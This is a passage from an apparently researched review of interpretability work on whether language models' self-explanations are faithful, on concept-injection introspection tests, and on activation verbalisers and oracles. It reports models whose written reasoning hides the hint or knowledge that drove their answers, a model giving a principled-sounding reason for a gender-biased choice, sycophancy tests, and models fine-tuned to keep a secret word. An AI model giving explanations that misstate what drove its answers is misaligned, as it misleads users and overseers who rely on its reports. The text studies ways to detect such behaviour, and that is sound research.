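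Planted hints are also becoming less useful for testing the strongest models, because these models follow them less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this a vanishing signal. When a model ignores the hint, researchers have no known influence to check its explanation against. They quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company acknowledged that it had no workable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful.

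Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites frontier models that answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also describes a case in which a model's knowledge of a real person called Wilson overrode the user's explicit request, but the written reasoning did not show this.

### Does an explanation help predict other answers?

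Mayne and colleagues therefore test what an explanation tells an observer. If a model says that it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, someone who reads this should be better at predicting its diagnosis for a similar but younger patient. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second question from the same dataset that differs in at most two details.
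3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first will answer the second question. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second question, and the researchers check both guesses.

If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ their accuracy with them, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

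The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations achieve. For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanations achieve 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, for a score of 30%. A score of 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative score means they reduce accuracy.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most concerned medical, employment or financial records, and some were moral dilemmas. Five models served as predictors. Explanations from every model improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The best explanations therefore removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

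Gains also varied by subject, from 42.8% for diabetes diagnoses to 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues also list how often each of ten models gave explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rates ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%, and were highest for the smallest models.

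Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently each time, but this randomness explains only part of the shortfall. For Qwen3-32B, the explanations achieved an NSG of 35.6%, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have achieved 77.8%.

A high NSG would not establish that an explanation describes the mechanism. Haiku's explanation that it carries the one and the true account of its two paths both predict the right answer to every sum that Haiku gets right, so predicting Haiku's answers cannot distinguish them. The test measures what Gauderis and colleagues call behavioural faithfulness, but it is harder to pass than the usual version because the explanation has to work on new inputs.

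Mayne and colleagues tested more directly for a link between explanations and internals. They replaced each of a model's explanations with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's internal states. If a model can draw on knowledge of itself, its own explanations should be more useful than the replacements.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with another model's |
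|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were consistently better than an outsider's, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues attribute this to privileged self-knowledge. The Gemma models do not produce a separate reasoning trace, so access to one cannot explain their advantage. But an outsider's explanation achieved about 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned did not depend on access to the model's internals. The remaining advantage could also have a simpler cause. A model that tends to give weight to chest pain may mention it when explaining one diagnosis and rely on it in the next, without any record of how it made the first. Its explanation would then be useful as a description of its general habits, but would not report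 a particular computation.

*Would this change your answer?* reports that, for Qwen3-8B, predictors that used interpretability tools anticipated the model's behaviour no better than one that had only the transcript, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Prediction is therefore a poor way to show that a method reads the mechanism, at least when the transcript already reveals so much about the behaviour. It is still attractive as a training reward because it does not require knowing the correct explanation.

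### Reporting an injected concept

To test whether a model can report on its internal state, it helps to know what that state contains. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, arranged this by putting a known concept there. To obtain a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activation for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding this vector $v$ to the residual stream at one layer changes the activation $h$ to

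$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject a "thought", and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A success required a coherent answer that reported an injection *before* mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. Without the condition about order, a model could find itself writing about amphitheatres for no reason and infer the injection from its own text, as happened in some trials.

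Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest models tested, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so a general bias towards agreement does not explain the result. But when the prompt did not mention injections and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers that suggested introspection in 2 of 50 trials.

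Lindsey requires four things of an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that influence must not run through the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just turning a tendency to write "bread" into the word "bread". Lindsey acknowledges that the experiment provides only indirect evidence that the models meet the last requirement. Much of the models' other output, such as the claim that a thought felt "overly intense", could be confabulation, which is specific and fluent but false.

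The check on unrelated questions matters a great deal for small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" whatever the question. Their effect on the detection question correlated at 0.999 with their effect on a factual question whose correct answer was "no".

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and separated noticing an injection from naming it. Both models noticed injections far more often than they named the concept. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it wrote "apple" 74.8% of the time. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete, pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept. Correct names became much rarer when the injection stopped before the model began its answer.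 This suggests that many correct names come from the injected vector pushing the model towards the word as it writes, rather than from the model recognising the concept.

Even Qwen's reports of noticing an injection were less specific than the headline rates suggest. At one of its best combinations of layer and injection strength, Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and answered "yes" in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections into itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that it did detect some injections. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model as into itself.

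*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked inside Google's Gemma3-27B to find how it detects injections. Features in layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Different layers handle the naming, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's account. Before it was trained as an assistant, the model reported an injection about as often when there was none (42.3%) as when there was one (39.5–41.7%). Removing the direction behind the assistant's refusals increased detection considerably but also caused some false alarms.

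| Study and model | Notices an injection | Notices and names it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey: Claude Opus 4.1, best setting | not separated | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Qwen3-235B, by layer | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald: Llama 3.1 405B, by layer | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*: Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
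| The same model with refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the studies used different concepts and strengths, and Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent answers. The control groups were also too small to rule out a low false-alarm rate. A model with a 5% false-alarm rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of producing none in 30 trials.

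Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the models may be detecting that something is odd, whatever its source. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often classified this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate option, neither model could reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from an injected thought. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test cannot establish introspection, not that the models lack it.

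They found a more basic problem in another kind of experiment, in which a model learns from examples to predict a label calculated from its own activations. A simple classifier given only the representations of the input words, before the model had processed them, predicted the label about as well as the model did. The model could therefore have predicted the label from the text alone, without access to the activations that defined it.

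*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) treats detecting anomalies as compatible with introspection. It counts noticing an internal change as introspective access if the model's report depends on the change and is more than a direct translation of it into words. A model biased towards answering "yes" is also less likely to pass its test, because the model has to say which of ten positions the researchers altered, or that they altered none. The disagreement is partly about how to define introspection. But even a true report that something is unusual gives very little information to someone who wants a description of a mechanism.

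A model's internal state can also affect its behaviour without the model reporting it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected states associated with pain into a model. The states changed its behaviour, and the researchers could still read them from its activations where it formed its answer. But the model reported them no more often than in matched controls, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher. After training, it could name the state without error, so a lack of information or vocabulary does not explain why it had failed to report it before. Other researchers had already fine-tuned models to report their internal states.

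### A standard for claims about self-explanation

When a model's explanation leaves out a hint that determined its answer, the model may have made up a justification from the answer alone, or the hint may still have influenced the computation that produced the explanation. The text of the explanation is consistent with both possibilities. Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard for deciding when there is enough evidence for the second.

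The central idea is to pair every measurement with a control that keeps the procedure as similar as possible but removes the identity of the variable, which here is the option that the hint named. Only the excess over the control counts as evidence:

$$\text{specific effect}=\Delta(I_C)-\Delta(I_0)$$

Here $\Delta(I_C)$ is the effect of the intervention meant to act through the hint, and $\Delta(I_0)$ is the effect of the control. Eftekharizadeh applied this to three common kinds of evidence in the hint experiment described above:

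| Apparent evidence | How it could arise without use of the hint | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the hint's effect on the explanation | these components matter for writing any fluent text | random components of the same type from the same layers |
| Patching states from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation | any foreign state would disturb it | states from a run in which the hint named another option |
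| A direction in the activations reveals which option the hint named | the model encodes this but does not use it | a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels |

None of the kinds of evidence held up in the three main models, though each looked promising at some stage. For Qwen3-1.7B, the effect on the explanation was too weak to attribute to particular components. Patching in states from the answering run moved the output by 0.194, but states from a run with a different hint moved it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting a state from another run, whatever the hint. Without that comparison, the first result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the explanation reuses the original computation.

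The third method found directions that recovered the hinted option almost perfectly, explaining 94% to 97% of the relevant variation. Erasing such a direction had its largest effect in Llama-3.2-3B, where it moved the output 0.28% as far as changing the hint itself would. This effect was small but statistically clear, and larger than that of a random direction matched to the usual spread of activations. However, the direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Many intervention studies use only a random direction as a control, and this result would have passed that test.

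Before looking at the final test data, Eftekharizadeh fixed three conditions for a positive result:

- The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hint direction, $\theta$, excludes zero.
- The control's effect, $\theta_0$, is less than half as large. More strictly, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $|\theta_0|/|\theta|$ must be below 0.5.
- The control's effect is close to zero in absolute terms, within a tenth of the effect of really changing the hint.

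A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met all three when the researcher replaced the hint's value along the direction instead of erasing it. But the edits along the hint direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as those along the random one, so the bigger effect may just reflect the bigger edits. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) raises a similar concern about concept injection, where researchers often compare the concept vector with a random vector of the same size. Two vectors of equal size can still do different amounts of damage to the network's processing.

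Under this standard, passing is necessary for a claim that the explanation uses the hint, but not sufficient. Failing means only that nobody has established the claim for the pathway tested. A failure here would not rule out use of the hint, because the intervention changed one direction at one position and the explaining run still had direct access to the sentence about the expert in the prompt. Passing would also be ambiguous. The model always had to explain the same answer, so changing the hinted option also meant that the expert no longer agreed with that answer. An effect could therefore come from the disagreement rather than from which option the expert named.

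## Can a model be taught to describe activations from labelled examples?

Asking a model to explain itself relies on whatever ability it already has to do so. A more direct method is to take an activation from the target model, insert it into a language model's input in place of a word, and ask that language model what the activation contains. A language model used this way is called a *verbaliser*, and it is often a copy of the target model because a copy already works with activations in the same format.

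Some verbalisers are not trained to describe activations, while others learn from examples that pair an activation and a question with a correct answer. Because researchers have no ground truth for a large model's activations, they have to get the answers from another source, and their choice affects what the verbaliser learns to report.

### Reading an activation without training

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out a general method with no training:

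1. Run the target model on a source prompt, such as one containing "CEO", and save the activation at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X".
3. Run the verbaliser on the second prompt up to a chosen layer, and replace the placeholder's activation with the saved one.
4. Let the verbaliser carry on from there and write its answer.

If $h_i^{\ell}$ is the saved activation, from layer $\ell$ and position $i$, the replacement is

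$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}\leftarrow f\big(h_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*}$ is the placeholder's activation in the verbaliser. The function $f$ leaves the activation unchanged when the two models are the same, and translates between formats when they differ. This is activation patching, used here to put a state into words.

In one example, the verbaliser was given the activation at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers. It produced descriptions of Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great, which suggests that the model takes several layers to resolve the name. On twelve tasks of reading a fact or attribute from an activation, the method did significantly better than trained probes on six and about as well on five.

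The method involves no training, so it needs no correct answers. But the verbaliser's later layers can add information that the activation lacks. If a verbaliser receives the activation for "CEO" and writes "runs a company", the word may have come from the activation and the definition from the verbaliser's own weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim only that information can be decoded from the activation with the help of the computation that follows.

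*SelfIE* (2024) similarly inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model explain it. Untrained verbalisers are sensitive to details such as how much the researcher scales the activation before inserting it, probably because the model was not trained to process an activation from another layer in place of a word.

### Where trained verbalisers get their answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned an existing language model, training it further to act as the verbaliser. For the training examples, another language model wrote instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, along with questions and answers about them. The target model then processed a conversation under one of these instructions. The verbaliser received the target's activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and was trained to give the prepared answer. Some of the activations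 came only from the conversation after the instruction, so the verbaliser had to infer the instruction from its influence on the later text.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied training to produce verbalisers that could answer questions unlike those they had seen. An *activation oracle* learns from about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | Source of the correct answer |
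|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about an instruction, as in LatentQA | 64,000 | the language model that wrote the instruction |
| Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive | 336,000 | labels in seven existing datasets |
| Predict the words before or after the activation's position | 600,000 | the text itself |

To ask whether a film review is positive, for example, a researcher might give the oracle the prompt "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", with one question mark for each of three activations. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds each saved activation $v_i$ to the activation $h_i$ at the matching question mark:

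$$h_i'=h_i+\|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

The double bars denote a vector's length. If $h_i$ has length 40 and $v_i$ has length 200, the formula shrinks $v_i$ to length 40 before adding it. This puts activations from different layers on the same scale, but the oracle receives only an activation's direction, not its original length. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the placeholder's activation, as Pan and colleagues had done. During training, the activations at these positions then grew to 20 times their normal length, or 100,000 times at a later insertion point.

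The training carries over to some new questions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, and the resulting oracle reached 84% to 92.5% accuracy on three kinds of classification it had not been trained on, where random guessing would score 50%.

All the correct answers in the table are about text, such as an instruction, a property of a passage, or the neighbouring words. None describes what an activation does in the target model. This training can directly teach a verbaliser to make only one of the four claims that a researcher might make about the "years" feature, the one about information. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their oracles trade mechanistic understanding for a simple way to ask questions.

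### Learning from the results of experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, instead took the answers from interpretability methods. They ran an existing method on the target model, wrote its result as a sentence $E$, and trained a second model, the *explainer*, to produce that sentence. For each example, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p$ that the explainer gives to $E$. The loss is 1.39 when this probability is 0.25 and 0.69 when it is 0.5, so reducing the loss makes the explainer more likely to write $E$. The three tasks differ in what the explainer receives and in where $E$ comes from:

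| Task | Loss for one example | What $E$ states |
|---|---|---|
| Feature labels | $-\log p(E\mid v,\ell)$ | the existing label for the feature with direction $v$ at layer $\ell$ |
| Patching outcomes | $-\log p(E\mid x,t,\ell,v)$ | whether and how the answer to prompt $x$ changed when researchers inserted $v$ at token $t$ and layers $\ell$ |
| Input ablation | $-\log p(E\mid x,\tilde x)$ | whether and how the answer changed when researchers removed $\tilde x$ from prompt $x$ |

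In a patching example, the target processes "Paris is the capital of" while part of its state comes from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer must predict whether the answer will change to Italy. In the ablation task, $\tilde x$ is a hint such as "Hint: B" at the end of a multiple-choice question.

The results of these three methods are not equally reliable, though Li, Guo and colleagues call them all "ground truth". The feature labels came from Neuronpedia and have the usual weaknesses of automatic labels. Their average simulation score was 0.433, compared with 0.451 for labels from the trained explainer, a difference the researchers attribute to noise in the existing labels. An explainer that learns from many labels can plausibly average out errors that vary between features, but it cannot correct errors that the labels share, such as describing what activates a feature and leaving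 out its effect on the output.

The patching and ablation results are measurements, so they are true of the intervention that produced them. They also describe causal effects, which feature labels usually do not. But each result covers only one change to one prompt, and a model can predict it correctly without describing the steps between the change and its effect.

### Does a model have an advantage in explaining itself?

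Li, Guo and colleagues also tested for *privileged access*, which would mean that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained on the same examples. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in both roles:

| Test | Target | Explaining itself | Other model explaining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to existing labels of unseen features | Llama | 76.2 | 70.3 |
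| Descriptions of full activations | Llama | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| Patching outcomes, exactly right | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Ablation outcomes, exactly right | Qwen | 83.4% | 58.1% |

The scores for full activations are simulation correlations multiplied by 100, so 49.7 means a correlation of 0.497. Describing full activations was the harder of the two description tests because the explainers had trained only on single features. Training made a large difference to the last two tasks. An untrained Qwen predicted only 5.0% of patching outcomes and 8.9% of ablation outcomes exactly. It rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, consistent with the earlier finding that models' outputs seldom mention the hints that influenced them.

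The largest gap, 49.7 compared with 21.1, is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than its size suggests. Llama's activations have a different length from those that Qwen's input layer accepts, so Qwen also had to learn a translation between the two, starting from random numbers. It evidently learned to translate single features much better than full activations. On full activations, Qwen scored lower than a method that copies the label of the most similar training feature, which scored 38.9. An untrained Llama scored 43.3 when the researchers tried five strengths and kept the best description.

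Results for other Llama models also suggest that the format matters. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6 when the translation between its activations and the target's started out random, and 33.8 when the researchers had first trained the translation to match the two. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target with similar activations, scored 49.3, almost the same as the target. Li, Guo and colleagues also conclude that an explainer does better when its activations resemble the target's. A model therefore has an advantage in explaining its own activations, but a close relative has nearly the same advantage.

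In the ablation task, the explainer received no activation, only the question and the hint. Qwen's advantage there may arise because fine-tuning left most of its knowledge and habits in place, so it can still work out what Qwen would answer without the hint.

The advantage is useful whatever its cause, because reference labels take a lot of work to produce and a model that learns from few of them reduces that work. With only 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 89% of its final score on full activations, while Qwen reached 46% of its own final score, which was lower.

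If the gap is mostly about format, a better translation should close it, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. Its system uses one verbaliser for several target models and trains a separate adapter, a small network that converts a target's activations into inputs the verbaliser can use. The adapter first learns to help the verbaliser reconstruct the original text, then both learn together to answer questions about it. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a verbaliser based on the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 0.369 for similarity in meaning to the correct answers. The same system with Llama as its own verbaliser scored 0.379, LatentQA 0.370 and an activation oracle 0.362.

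The system depends on the activations. When the researchers removed them but kept the trained verbaliser, it became much worse at retrieving facts and summarising, though it kept much of its improvement on classification. But all the questions were about the original text, such as a person's profession. The results therefore show that one model can learn to read such content from another's activations, but not that it can describe what the other model computed from the text.

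### Could the verbaliser answer from the text alone?

Anyone who has the target model's prompt can read it without a verbaliser. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether verbalisers provide anything more. They define *privileged information* as what a researcher can learn by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it.

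They started with a test from earlier work, which asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The target processes a text that mentions the United States, for instance, and the verbaliser should answer "dollar". As a control, they gave the verbaliser's original model the text and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

| Model | LatentQA-style tuning | Patchscopes | Text only |
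|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only control matched the better verbaliser on Llama and outperformed it on Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. A high score on this test therefore does not show that a verbaliser has found anything beyond the input.

The text-only control has an advantage, though, because the verbaliser never sees the text. To test whether the text could be recovered from the activations, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained an *inversion* model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct it. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama, whose accuracy, averaged over the six kinds of fact, was again 0.64. When the inversion model received a single activation instead of one for every token, its reconstructions were less accurate, and the results matched those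 of Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks.

This does not prove that the LatentQA-style verbaliser works by reconstructing the text, since two different procedures can reach the same accuracy. On individual tasks, the verbaliser was better than reconstruction at naming an athlete's sport and worse at naming a food's country of origin. But the benchmark cannot distinguish a verbaliser that reads the target model's knowledge from one that recovers the words "United States" and adds "dollar" from its own knowledge.

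### People only the target knows

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues invented people and fine-tuned the target on biographies and interviews about them. They then asked the verbaliser about each person's country and favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game. In the first version of the dataset, the details fit stereotypes suggested by the person's name. The second version shuffled the details among the people, and in the third the details were themselves made up. The averages over the six questions are:

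| Details about the invented people | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA-style tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The verbalisers seemed to work when they could guess the answer from the name, but mostly failed otherwise. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on the shuffled details, but it had one attempt per verbaliser layer, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it appeared in any attempt. With shuffled details, the verbaliser's answers matched the original stereotyped facts better than the facts the target had learned.

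The verbaliser might have scored zero on the made-up details for reasons other than ignoring the target's knowledge. The correct answers included invented terms that the verbaliser had never encountered, so it might have partly detected something but been unable to name it. The activations might also not contain the answers, because a model that has just read a person's name does not need to recall that person's favourite board game until someone asks about it.

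A follow-up experiment supports the second possibility. It used 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers to each question, which left enough examples to train a linear probe. The researchers also taught the facts to the verbaliser. On held-out people, the probe's average accuracy was only 0.25, even though it had trained directly on the correct answers, and the LatentQA-style verbaliser's was 0.24. Random guessing among ten equally likely answers would give about 0.10. If these activations are typical, they contain little of this knowledge in a form that a simple method can read, and even a good verbaliser might not have done much better.

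A reversed experiment avoids this difficulty. The researchers taught the made-up facts to the verbaliser and not to the target, so the target's activations could not contain them. The LatentQA-style verbaliser still gave the "correct" answer 27% of the time, slightly more often than when the target did know the facts. It presumably recovered the name from the activation and supplied the rest from its own memory. This is the more serious result, because a reader would mistake the verbaliser's knowledge for the target's, and the error cannot be blamed on the activations.

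Researchers should credit a correct answer to the target only if the verbaliser could not have produced it from its own knowledge. This is hard to establish when the verbaliser is a copy of the target, because the two models have nearly the same knowledge.

### Recovering what fine-tuning has added

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on knowledge that the target model had but its copy lacked. They fine-tuned only the target on their own version of the dataset of invented people, with shuffled details, and trained the oracles only on the original models. The fine-tuned model then processed "My name is" followed by a person's name, and the oracle had to give that person's details.

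On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained verbaliser to about 14% for the full activation oracle. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, though the amount of training data made no clear difference to its accuracy. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given answer, so guessing would rarely do as well. The oracles had never learned the facts and the prompt did not contain them, so at least some of the answers must have come from the target's activations.

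This counters the claim that verbalisers cannot report information that only the target model has, but it does not contradict the earlier scores of zero. Karvonen and colleagues used ordinary foods and sports, which the oracle can name, and did not test the made-up ones. Their dataset also has the problem that the probe results pointed to. The fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, so it is unclear how much of the knowledge an activation would contain.

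The oracles did better relative to other methods at finding secret words. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about one word without ever saying it. The prompt was "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" Neither the prompt nor the oracle's own knowledge could supply the word, so the oracle had to find it from the target's activations. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best previous method that uses the model's internals.

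However, such fine-tuning may leave unusually clear traces. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that an oracle could detect a push towards pirate speech that was too weak to visibly change the model's writing. They suggest that training a model to have one hidden trait may add a similar constant push to its activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit this by using ordinary conversation for 90% of the secret-word models' fine-tuning data. Even so, finding a word that influences everything a model does is probably easier than finding out how the model reached a particular answer.

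### The same words with different states behind them

Jakkli and colleagues tested the published oracles on ordinary reasoning by Qwen3-32B. To rule out answers recovered from nearby words, they wrote 25 problems in two versions, one with all the necessary information and one with some missing. A problem about a swimming pool, for example, gave the pool's length and width in one version and only its floor area in the other. They found 54 neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted the same phrase into its work on both versions. They then gave the oracle the activations at that phrase and asked it whether the model was missing information.

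The words were identical, so only the earlier context could make the activations differ. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and never correctly identified what was missing. As with the invented people, the activations at such an unremarkable phrase may not have contained the difference. But the oracle did not express uncertainty, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

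Many of its other answers were too vague to be wrong. Of 77 answers about the model's reasoning, 49.4% were generic statements, such as that the model was "uncertain about its calculations". Some of the more specific answers were about a different problem. For example, when the problem was how many ice cubes would be left in a frying pan, the oracle's answer was about how many eggs two hens had laid.

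Some results were more encouraging. The researchers collected 2,300 points at which the model was about to reconsider its work, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the answers were both correct and specific. After the researchers discarded those that a language model could have given from the preceding text, about 100 answers remained, or 5% of the total. These suggest that the oracle picks up information beyond the text, but far too rarely to be relied on.

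*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that some of the poor results come from how researchers score the oracles. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "no" to every yes-or-no question, but the probability they assign to "yes" can still be informative. In a test for *sycophancy*, where a model adjusts its answer to please the user, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which uses those probabilities, was 0.83.

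This is a good reason to look beyond accuracy, but it may not explain the earlier findings, because Jakkli and colleagues had already reported AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60 for their own sycophancy test. The difference could come from model size, the choice of activations, or whether they calculated the AUC from final answers instead of probabilities.

The number of activations an oracle receives also matters. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack and rated its answers out of 5. The answers averaged 1.26 when the oracle received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The underlying model scored below 2.10 when it read the full text instead.

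### Rewording the question

An oracle's answer also depends on how the researcher words the question. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used an oracle to investigate whether a model settles on its answer before it writes out its reasoning. As a positive control, the study gave the oracle activations from a point where the model had already written its recommendation, so the oracle should have found the answer easily. It was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and in 7 of 16 when asked "What is the model recommending?" about the same activations.

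That is an increase of about 31 percentage points from a change that would hardly matter to a person, although the exact size is uncertain with only 16 cases. Even the better wording fell short of the researchers' preset standard of about 10 cases. A question that listed the possible answers did meet the standard. The researchers suspect that such questions are closer to the yes-or-no questions in the oracle's training. An oracle may therefore find no sign of something because of how the question is worded, so a negative result means little unless the same wording has worked in a case where the answer is known.

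Karvonen and colleagues partly allowed for this in their secret-keeping tests. They wrote two questions for each task and chose the better one using separate validation prompts. A researcher investigating an unknown model has no prompts with known answers to use for this choice.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles on secret words and found that the confidence numbers the oracles wrote gave no useful signal for any of them. Agreement between repeated answers was informative. When the researchers could list the possible words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better still.

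Bauer and colleagues found a similar benefit from comparing repeated answers. On one version of the secret-word task, 46.6% of an oracle's single answers were correct. When they kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were correct, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Checking for agreement can catch errors that vary between attempts, but it would not catch a verbaliser that consistently reports a fact from its own memory.

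### Better answers to learn from

Bauer and colleagues attribute some of the vagueness and invention to the LatentQA examples. If a question asks for a detail of the prompt that the activations do not contain, training still rewards the verbaliser for producing the prepared answer, which teaches it to guess. They therefore built new examples from the target's own reasoning. A language model splits a chain of thought into two parts and writes a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text. The correct answer comes from the second part.

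Bauer and colleagues measured the effect on a set of tests for oracles, with scores adjusted so that chance performance is 0. Replacing the LatentQA examples raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Adding activations from several layers, more text written by the target itself and stronger insertion raised it to 0.435. The oracles' score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, but the researchers say the oracles still invent details frequently.

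Such answers are closer to the target's computation than facts about a prompt are, because they concern what the target does next, but they still describe text. An oracle could learn to predict that the target will reconsider a calculation without learning which internal state causes it to. The division into two parts also depends on a language model's guess about what the activations contain, and nobody checks that guess against the activations.

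Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on narrow tasks with known correct answers. The oracles consistently matched linear probes but never did significantly better. A probe takes much less compute and cannot fill gaps with its own knowledge of the world, so it is the better choice when researchers have enough labelled examples of exactly what they want to detect. Verbalisers are more useful for open questions that have no labelled examples. Bauer and colleagues expect that training verbalisers for such questions by having a second model rebuild the activation from the description will eventually work better than training them to predict neighbouring words.

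## Can reconstruction replace correct answers as a training signal?

Verbalisers that learn from labelled examples can train only on questions whose answers researchers already have. Another approach uses the activation itself as the answer. One model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the description scores. Researchers don't need to know what an activation means, so they can train on activations from any text.

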